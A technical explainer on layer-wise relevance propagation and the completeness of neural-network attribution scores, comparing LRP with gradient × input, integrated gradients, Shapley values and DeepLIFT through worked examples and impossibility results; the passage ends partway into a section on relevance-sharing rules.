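# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the completeness of attribution scores

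## Background: dividing a network's output among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Suppose a network that classifies photographs returns a score of 5 for "cat". LRP passes that 5 backward through the network, splitting it at every layer among the units that produced it, until each pixel has a share. A unit's share is called its relevance, written R. Relevance is one kind of attribution score, a number that represents how much one input, or one unit inside the network, contributed to one output. Many attribution methods only rank the inputs. *HiLRP* (2026) describes LRP as instead decomposing the prediction. The shares are meant to add up to the output, a property called completeness.

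Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in the journal PLOS ONE, in a paper titled *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. They worked on image classifiers, both neural networks and older Bag of Words models, which summarize an image by the local patterns that occur in it. They argued that a classifier's yes-or-no answer doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies. They defined LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the units above, and it must pass the same total to the units below. Any rule that meets these constraints counts as LRP, which is why the method has so many variants.

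Layer-wise relevance propagation was first used on images but was soon extended to other data. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to text, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* applied it to the way people walk. More recently, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies it to language models that also take other kinds of input. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) use it to identify which genes drive a model's classification of a cell.

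### Layers and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Unit j of a layer takes the values xᵢ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bⱼ (the bias), and applies an activation function g:

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. A common choice for the activation function g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without an activation function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which would be easy to divide among the inputs.

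The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A language model does the same with one logit for each entry in its vocabulary. Attribution usually starts from the logit rather than the probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the quantity to be explained as the logit, and Bach and colleagues skipped the softmax when they explained a classifier of handwritten digits.

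*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a practical reason for this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is a sigmoid (a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1) of their sum. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, x₁ gets credit for the full rise of 0.5 above the sigmoid's value at zero. If x₂ is also 100, the output is barely higher, so the two inputs split the same 0.5 and the credit for x₁ falls to 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. In both cases, x₁ contributes 100 to the sum that goes into the sigmoid.

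### Gradient × input

Dividing a linear model's output among its inputs takes no special method. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, then input i contributes wᵢxᵢ. LRP is an attempt to find a similar division for networks whose output is not a sum of separate terms for each input.

The most obvious tool for a deep network is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input. A derivative measures how fast the output changes when one input moves a little. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of what this leaves out. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the sums invested. If the person puts 100 into the first and 5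 into the second, the capital comes to 155, and 105 of that is due to the first. The gradient shows where the next unit of money would add most, not how much each investment contributed to the total. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same point about images: a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is also present in the picture.

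Multiplying the two pieces of information together yields gradient × input, the attribution

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the output under explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues read it as a first-order estimate of how much of the output would disappear if input i were zero. It is only an estimate, because the derivative describes the network near the present input, and on the way down to zero some ReLU may switch on or off.

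Bach and colleagues were sceptical of derivatives taken at the input itself. They wanted to account for the function's value at that point, and noted that the derivative there has no direct relationship to that value. For a large class of networks, though, the simplest form of LRP is the same as gradient × input.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

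h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input x = (1, 2), the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is y = 3 + 2 = 5.

The backward pass starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its value, 5. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. Here h₁ contributes 3 to the output and h₂ contributes 2 (after multiplication by its weight of 2), so R(h₁) = 3 and R(h₂) = 2.

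We next divide the relevance of h₁, which is 3. The value of h₁ is also 3, made up of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so x₁ receives a relevance of 1 and x₂ receives 2.

The other hidden unit has a value of 1, the sum of +3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, so the proportions are 3/1 and −2/1. Multiplying the unit's relevance of 2 by these proportions gives 6 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. Adding the contributions from both hidden units gives R(x₁) = 1 + 6 = 7 and R(x₂) = 2 − 4 = −2.

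| Layer | Relevance of each unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Output | y: 5 | 5 |
| Hidden | h₁: 3, h₂: 2 | 5 |
| Input | x₁: 7, x₂: −2 | 5 |

Gradient × input gives the same result in fewer steps. At this input both ReLUs are on, so the network behaves like y = (x₁ + x₂) + 2(3x₁ − x₂) = 7x₁ − x₂. The derivatives are 7 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 7 and −2. Shrikumar and colleagues showed why the two methods agree. LRP divides by the value of h₂ when it splits that unit's relevance, but the relevance already contains that value as a factor. The two cancel, leaving a product of weights, which is a derivative. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule in any network whose only activation function is ReLU.

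The scores add up to the output, 5, and would still match the output if we had chosen other numbers. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) contains a short proposition that gradient × input scores add up exactly to the output in every ReLU network without biases. Sarpong and Commey's survey is therefore too strict in saying that gradient × input is complete only when the function is linear. The small network above is nonlinear, since its ReLUs switch off for other inputs, but its scores are still complete.

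### What a negative score means

The score of −2 for x₂ marks evidence against the output. Bach and colleagues interpreted the signs this way from the start, treating a positive score as evidence for the presence of whatever the classifier detects and a negative score as evidence against it. In the example, x₂ adds 2 through h₁ and subtracts 4 through h₂, for a net score of −2. Because other inputs can have negative scores, a single input's score can exceed the whole output, as the 7 for x₁ does.

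When Bach and colleagues explained why a network classified an image of a handwritten digit as a "4", much of the positive relevance lay on the blank area at the top of the digit. The same area was evidence against the class "9", because a 9 has a stroke there that closes the loop. When two classes are hard to tell apart, one can also explain the difference between their logits. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do this for closely related types of blood cell, so that a positive score is evidence for one type and a negative score is evidence for the other.

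Requiring the scores to add up does not ensure that their signs are sensible. Suppose each hidden unit in the example shared its relevance according to the absolute size of the contributions. Then x₁ would receive 3/5 of h₂'s relevance of 2, x₂ would receive 2/5, and the input scores would become 2.2 and 2.8. They still sum to 5, but x₂, which lowers the output, now has the larger positive score. Bach and colleagues used a similar counterexample, for a linear classifier, to show that many divisions satisfy the sum and that some of them do not describe the classifier realistically. Their preferred rules keep the sign of each contribution.

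### What a transformer adds

Most current language models are transformers, which contain several operations that the small network above lacks. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. LRP treats these vectors as the inputs and assigns a relevance score to each number in them. A token's score is the sum of the scores in its vector. When a name spans several tokens, their scores can be added too. For example, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues sum over the pieces of a gene's name to get one score per gene.

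Models represent word order with a positional encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. Some models add it to the embedding, and others build it into the attention step. This encoding can carry a lot of information. For example, some of the cell models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined receive a cell as a list of genes sorted from most to least active, so a gene's position reflects its activity. Relevance was concentrated at the start of the list and declined steadily after that. This pattern alone could not show whether the early genes mattered because of their biology or their position.

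The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. The first main part of a block is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the key's length, is a matching score, and a softmax turns all the matching scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

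Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A block usually runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The second main part is a feed-forward layer, a small ordinary network that processes each token's vector separately.

A residual connection around each part of the block adds that part's input to its output, so a token's vector can also pass upward unchanged. A normalization layer rescales each vector, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. After the last block, the logit of a candidate token is the dot product of the final vector with a row of weights for that token.

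LRP can stop partway through such a model and score its internal units. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to measure how much each head of a translation model contributed to the highest logit. In every layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest. They then removed heads using a method that does not rely on LRP. On one English–Russian dataset, they could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder (the half of the model that processes the source sentence) with a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The heads that remained longest were largely of the types to which LRP had given high relevance. This is decent support for LRP's scores for whole heads, but it provides little evidence about its scores for individual input words.

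The method in the worked example does not cover every operation in a transformer. The rules of Bach and colleagues apply directly to any unit that computes a function of a sum in which each term depends on a single input. But attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the tokens. Normalization divides by a quantity that depends on every entry of the vector. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists the attention softmax and the normalization layer as the places where relevance is not conserved without special rules.

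### Checking scores against the model

Attribution scores can add up to the network's output and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which the scores match what the model depends on. A heatmap can look right to a person without being faithful, for example by covering the cat in a photograph when the classifier relies on the sofa. For this reason, Bach and colleagues refused to grade their heatmaps by how well they traced a digit's shape, because the blank space at the top of a 4 lies outside the shape but matters a great deal.

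Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers experiment with the input instead. A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one input is removed. Ancona and colleagues compute it by setting that input to zero and subtracting the new output from the original.

In the worked example, setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 7, so its leave-one-out score is −2, the same as its LRP score. Setting x₁ to zero gives h₂ an input of −2, so its ReLU outputs zero. h₁ falls to 2, and the output drops from 5 to 2. The leave-one-out score of x₁ is therefore 3, while its LRP score is 7. Both scores are correct, but LRP divides up the output that the network produced, while leave-one-out compares that output with the output for a different input, where a different set of units is active. The leave-one-out scores add up to 1, not 5, so they do not divide the output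 among the inputs.

A perturbation test alters many inputs in order of their scores and tracks the output. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly when the test starts with the highest-scoring inputs, and slowly when it starts with those scoring near zero.

Bach and colleagues ran an early version, which they called pixel flipping, on a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy. Pixel values ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, and they flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. On roughly two thousand test images of 3s and 4s, the prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, and very slowly when they started with those whose relevance was closest to zero. To test negative scores, they computed the relevance for the class "8" on images of a 3 and flipped the pixels with the most negative scores. At some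 intermediate stages, the network classified the altered images as 8s.

Bach and colleagues acknowledged that digits suit this test unusually well because nearly every pixel is either black or white, so flipping it has an obvious meaning. Pixels in photographs have no such natural opposite, and the researchers remarked that a grey box may hide a flower but will do little to hide a grey road.

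## Completeness and conservation: what each one says

In the worked example, the output had a relevance of 5, and the input scores also summed to 5. We can make four separate claims about such a result. In these claims, R(i←k) denotes the relevance that neuron k passes down to neuron i, one of its inputs. As before, a neuron's own relevance, R(i), is the sum of what it receives from above.

| Claim | Equation |
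|---|---|
| Conservation at neuron k | Σᵢ R(i←k) = R(k) |
| Conservation between layers | total R in layer l = total R in layer l + 1 |
| Completeness without a baseline | total R of the inputs = f(x) |
| Completeness relative to a baseline x′ | total score of the inputs = f(x) − f(x′) |

Bach and colleagues built LRP on the condition for single neurons, which is stricter than the one for layers. In the worked example, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ had relevances of 3 and 2. If h₁ passed down 4 and h₂ passed down 1, the layer total would still be 5, but neither unit would conserve its relevance.

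Completeness constrains only the sum of the attribution scores, so a method that never propagates relevance through internal neurons can still satisfy it. In one version the scores sum to f(x), and in the other they sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. The two agree only when f(x′) = 0, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the second version in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They add that the same property had been sought in the work on LRP, although Bach and colleagues had asked for a decomposition of f(x) itself.

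The version without a baseline relies on the output having a meaningful zero. Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier whose output is positive when the object is present and negative when it is absent, so zero marks the greatest uncertainty. For a classifier that outputs a probability, they suggested subtracting 0.5. A language model's logits have no such zero, because adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to the total distributed among the inputs.

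### From single neurons to the whole network

For a network made of clean layers, Bach and colleagues derived conservation between layers from conservation at each neuron by changing the order of a sum:

Σₖ R(k) = Σₖ Σᵢ R(i←k) = Σᵢ Σₖ R(i←k) = Σᵢ R(i)

The first step uses conservation at each neuron k of the upper layer, and the last uses the definition of R(i). Repeating the argument from the output down to the inputs gives completeness without a baseline.

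Residual connections can break layer-by-layer conservation because they skip layers. Suppose the worked example had one, so that y = h₁ + 2h₂ + x₁. The output for x = (1, 2) is now 6, but the hidden units still have relevances of 3 and 2, which total 5. The remaining 1 is on the connection that bypasses the hidden layer. A proof that covers such networks has to track relevance through individual nodes instead of layers.

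Draw the network as a directed acyclic graph, with a node for every number that the network computes, an arrow from i to k if the computation of k uses i, and no loops. The output node starts with relevance f(x). The proof needs two conditions:

1. Every node that is not an input passes down exactly as much relevance as it received.
2. Every node without incoming arrows is an input, so relevance cannot come to rest anywhere else.

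We process the nodes in the reverse of the order in which the network computed them. We claim that, at every step, the relevance at the inputs and at the nodes not yet processed sums to f(x).

At the start, only the output node has any relevance, so the total relevance is f(x). Each node k is processed after all the nodes that use it, so by then it has received all its relevance. If k is an input, it keeps that relevance. Otherwise, it passes R(k) down to nodes that have not yet been processed, and conservation requires the amounts it passes to add up to R(k). The total stays the same in both cases. After the last node is processed, only the inputs have any relevance left, so their scores sum to f(x).

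Branching needs no special treatment. A node that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from each of them before passing any back. A residual connection is another branch, which ends at an addition. In the extended example, x₁ receives 1 from h₁, 6 from h₂ and 1 over the residual connection, for a score of 8, while x₂ keeps its −2. The scores sum to 6, as conservation requires.

The same bookkeeping covers networks that break the conditions. If node k passes down e(k) more than it received, the running total changes by e(k) at that step. If some relevance comes to rest at a node that is not an input, the inputs end up with that much less. Therefore:

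total R of the inputs = f(x) + Σₖ e(k) − (relevance that stopped elsewhere)

A wrong total at the inputs can always be traced to particular operations, but a correct total doesn't rule out errors, because two errors of opposite sign can cancel.

The proof holds for any way of dividing a node's relevance, as long as the division is defined, and the node's activation function need not be differentiable or even continuous. Bach and colleagues pointed out that dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions fails when the contributions sum to exactly zero, and that the rule needs an adjustment in that case.

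### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline they use is a black image for image models and all-zero embeddings for text models. No real text has all-zero embeddings, but they argue that training gives unimportant words short vectors, so zero can reasonably represent absence.

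They require that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. They call this sensitivity (a). Gradients fail it. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the derivative at 2 is zero, and so is gradient × input. (This network has biases, so the earlier result that gradient × input is complete does not apply to it.)

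Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying its average, ½, by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output of f at the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ at that point. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the scores, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0), or f(x) − f(x′).

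The original statement of this result required only that f be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the scores for that path are undefined. Lerma and Lucas repaired the theorem by requiring that f be Lipschitz continuous (its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks meet the first requirement and fail the second only on exceptional paths.

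Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. This check relies on completeness, which also lets each attribution be read as a percentage of the score. In the same paper, they studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, they attributed 46% of the score to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. Because the shares total 100%, about 57% must have come from the features of single atoms.

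The straight line is only one possible path. Lerma and Lucas consider f = x₁x₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Whatever the path, the two areas fill a square of area 1, so the scores sum to the change in the output. But the path determines how that total is split. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 before changing x₂ gives the whole total to x₂, and the opposite order gives it to x₁.

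### Shapley values and DeepLIFT

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a network, the method starts at the baseline and switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values, crediting each input with the resulting change in the output. It then averages each input's credit over all orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe this as an average over n! paths for n inputs.

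Game theorists call completeness "efficiency." Within any one order, the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), because each step starts where the last one ended. Every order gives this same total, so averaging over orders doesn't change it.

In the original worked example with a baseline of zero, switching x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 7, and switching x₂ then lowers it to 5. In the other order, x₂ raises the output to 2 and x₁ then raises it to 5. The Shapley value of x₁ is (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and that of x₂ is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. Integrated gradients gives 7 and −2, as LRP did, because both ReLUs stay active along the whole line from zero to the input.

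Changing the baseline also changes the scores. The baseline (0, 2) differs from the input only in x₁, and the output at that baseline is 2. Integrated gradients now gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0, which add up to the now smaller difference between the two outputs, 5 − 2.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT is the closest of these methods to LRP. It also works backward through the network, but it distributes differences instead of values. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, and records the difference Δ between each neuron's two activations. The contributions to a neuron must sum to that neuron's Δ, a requirement that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls summation-to-delta.

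To get from single neurons to the whole network, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier m(a, b) is the contribution of a to b divided by Δa. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) sets out the rules: for a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights, and for an activation function, the Rescale rule divides the difference in its output by the difference in its input. Multipliers combine like derivatives, by multiplication along each route and addition across routes. For inputs xᵢ, intermediate neurons tⱼ and output y, this gives

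Σᵢ m(xᵢ, y)Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(tⱼ, y) Σᵢ m(xᵢ, tⱼ)Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(tⱼ, y)Δtⱼ = Δy

The argument is the same as for LRP, with differences in place of values. Biases contribute nothing, because a bias is the same in both runs and its difference is zero. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input to the ReLU changes by −2 and its output by −1, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½, and x gets the full score of 1.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP family of Shapley-based methods, rewrites summation-to-delta as f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ, where φᵢ is the score of input i and φ₀ is the output at the reference. In this form, completeness relative to a baseline also accounts for all of f(x), but φ₀ is not attributed to any input.

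### The constant function

LRP's basic definition sets no such part aside, and this leads to an objection. Besides sensitivity (a), Sundararajan and colleagues require sensitivity (b), which says that an input on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that no method can be complete without a baseline and also satisfy sensitivity (b).

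The proof takes a function that returns the same nonzero number c for every input. The function depends on none of its inputs, so every score is zero by sensitivity (b). But completeness requires the scores to sum to c, so c would have to be zero, a contradiction. The contradiction disappears with a baseline, because the scores then have to sum to f(x) − f(x′) = c − c = 0.

The argument assumes that the class of models includes a nonzero constant function. The class of ReLU networks without biases does not include one, because these networks return zero when every input is zero. For these networks, gradient × input is complete without a baseline. It also satisfies sensitivity (b), because a function that ignores an input has a derivative of zero with respect to that input.

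A defender of LRP can treat a bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1 and whose weight is b. In a network that returns a constant, these neurons receive all the relevance and the real inputs receive none. Relevance is still conserved at every step, and the scores of the inputs and biases together sum to f(x).

This restores conservation, but the inputs' scores now sum to f(x) minus the absorbed relevance (the part that ended in biases) instead of to f(x) itself. SHAP's φ₀ is also a part that no input receives, but the user sets it by choosing a baseline, and it is the same for every example explained. Absorbed relevance results from the backward pass. It varies from one example to the next, depends on the rule for sharing relevance, and can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

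The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) illustrates the drawback. At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the last bias. That bias receives all the relevance and x receives none, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output. DeepLIFT avoids such zeros by using a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP does too, but its basic rule has no baseline and here gives x the same zero as gradient × input.

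Bach and colleagues made the opposite choice in an example with a linear classifier, where they divided the bias b equally and added b/V to the score of each of the V inputs. The input scores then sum to f(x), but if the classifier always outputs a constant c, every input gets a score of c/V, which violates sensitivity (b).

### How little the sum fixes

Completeness provides only one equation for the 10,000 scores of a 100 × 100 pixel image. If a set of scores is complete, adding any numbers that sum to zero produces another complete set. The simplest complete method gives each of n inputs the score f(x)/n. These scores reveal only the model's output, which the user already knew.

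Conservation at every neuron still allows this method. If each neuron divides its relevance equally among its inputs, whatever the weights, then every step conserves relevance. The proof above therefore applies, and in a fully connected network each input receives exactly f(x)/n.

Bach and colleagues suggested adding an ordering constraint to conservation. If a neuron's relevance and the sum of the contributions to it are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should receive at least as much relevance as one with a smaller positive contribution. Equal shares also satisfy this constraint.

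For the worked example, with zero as the baseline where a method needs one, all of the following are complete:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP with shares by absolute size | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Equal shares are easy to reject because they give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Choosing between integrated gradients and Shapley values is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because raising either input alone from the baseline leaves the minimum at 0. The researchers prefer integrated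 gradients for other reasons but concede that the choice here is somewhat subjective.

Completeness does not guarantee sensitivity (a), although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it does. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that completeness implies sensitivity (a) for integrated gradients only because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every unchanged input a score of zero. A method that always assigned the whole difference in output to the first input would be complete, but it would give the second input a score of zero even when only the second had changed.

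Lundstrom and colleagues also corrected a broader claim, that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores) while giving scores that don't depend on how a network implements its function. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users. The theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's output can fall as an input grows. Lundstrom and colleagues recovered a version of the theorem by adding the requirement that no score be negative if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The methods that remain are averages over paths on which each input moves in only one direction. These include both integrated gradients and Shapley values, so even this longer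 list of requirements does not determine the scores in the example of the minimum.

Completeness also does not specify what a score should indicate about a variable. A model may use a variable that has no statistical association with the target, for instance to subtract noise from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP among the methods that give such variables nonzero scores.

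Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that if a function depends on a single input, completeness and sensitivity (b) together require that input to receive the whole difference f(x) − f(x′). The score then depends only on the function's values at x and at the baseline x′, and reflects nothing else about its shape.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this limitation is general. They ask whether a user can infer from the scores how the model would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

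Consider two models with one input, the baseline 0 and the input 2:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

B(x) = min(x, 3 − x)

A and B both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that is complete relative to the baseline must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 2, raising x increases A and decreases B.

The theorem covers methods that meet two requirements. First, the method must be complete for every model in the class, every input and every baseline. The baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case f(x′) is the average output over that distribution. Second, the method must satisfy a restricted form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must be the same as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients (for suitably smooth functions) and SHAP meet both requirements.

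There are two further assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values beyond the neighbourhood that interests the user, and that the baseline distribution puts some probability on values just outside that neighbourhood, within an interval around it. The second is that the class of models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

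Now let a user look at the scores and decide between two possible behaviours of the model near x, such as rising and falling. Let p₀ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and p₁ the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves exactly 1. The proof generalizes the example of A and B. Whatever the model does near x, one can change its behaviour far from x so that the average output over the baseline gives the feature any desired score. Two models that behave in opposite ways near x can therefore receive identical scores.

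Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods satisfying certain requirements cannot guarantee an answer to questions about small changes. The requirements are compatible, and well-known methods satisfy them. Sarpong and Commey's survey misstates the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. When the output at x = 1 is explained using a baseline distribution with mean zero and an average of xⁿ between ½ and 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. They show that the plain gradient is reliable for questions about very small changes.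 For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model at many nearby points, which takes about 20,000 evaluations in their example with ten features.

LRP does not meet the conditions of the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as depending on the function, the baseline and the input, whereas LRP also depends on how the network computes the function. Because LRP has no baseline, the sum of its scores cannot equal f(x) minus the average output for every choice of baseline. In ReLU networks without biases, LRP is complete relative to a baseline of zero, but the theorem requires a richer class of models. With one positive input, a ReLU network without biases can only compute a straight line through the origin, so it can represent neither A nor B.

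Basic LRP gives different scores for A and B. For A, x gets a score of 2 and the bias gets −1. A ReLU network can compute B for positive x as x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5), and there x gets −2 and the bias gets 3. The signs of x's scores match the slopes, as they must for gradient × input when x is positive. These scores can reflect the slope only because the biases receive the rest of the output. If a variant of LRP reassigned the biases' relevance to the inputs to make their scores complete, x would get a score of 1 in both models, and the scores would no longer distinguish them.

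## Linear layers, biases and the rules that share relevance

In a linear layer, an LRP rule sets what fraction of a neuron's relevance goes to each of its inputs. We write zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i to neuron j, so that zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. Input i receives relevance R(i←j) = sᵢⱼR(j) from neuron j, where sᵢⱼ is its fraction. The inputs together receive all of R(j) when these fractions sum to 1. Otherwise the bias, or a stabilizer that the rule adds, absorbs the difference.

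We can compare the rules on one neuron with inputs x = (1, 2), weights w = (3, −1) and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the output is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, which we take as the neuron's relevance.

### The basic rule and the epsilon-rule

The basic rule, which the earlier worked example used, shares relevance in proportion to the contributions:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / zⱼ

The contributions of the inputs add up to zⱼ − bⱼ, so their fractions add up to 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ, and the bias absorbs the remaining bⱼ/zⱼ. In the example, the inputs get 3 and −2 and the bias gets 1, so the input scores add up to only half the output. A negative bias absorbs a negative amount. If the bias were −0.5, the output would be 0.5, but the inputs would still get 3 and −2, which add up to twice the output.

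The basic rule is undefined when zⱼ is zero and can produce very large scores when zⱼ is close to zero. Suppose a neuron without a bias has contributions of 100 and −99.9. Its output is 0.1, and the fractions are 1,000 and −999. They sum to 1, so the neuron conserves relevance, but each input's score is about a thousand times as large in magnitude as the relevance the neuron received.

The epsilon-rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

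sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))

Here sign(zⱼ) is 1 if zⱼ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. The inputs now receive the fraction (zⱼ − bⱼ)/(zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)), the bias absorbs bⱼ/(zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)), and the stabilizer absorbs the rest, which is ε/(zⱼ + ε) for positive zⱼ. With ε = 0.5, the example neuron gives 2.4 and −1.6 to its inputs and 0.8 to its bias, and the stabilizer absorbs 0.4.

The stabilizer removes the largest share of relevance from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 0.5, the neuron with an output of 0.1 loses 83% of its relevance, and its fractions shrink from about 1,000 to about 167. Losses compound across layers. If stabilizers removed a fifth of the relevance in each of ten layers, as in the example, only 11% would reach the inputs. A very small ε avoids this loss but does little to limit the large fractions.

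### Rules that favour positive contributions

Large scores of opposite sign make a heatmap noisy, and several rules reduce these scores by giving positive contributions more weight. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) used the gamma-rule for this purpose in vision transformers. They kept the epsilon-rule for language models, where they saw no noise.

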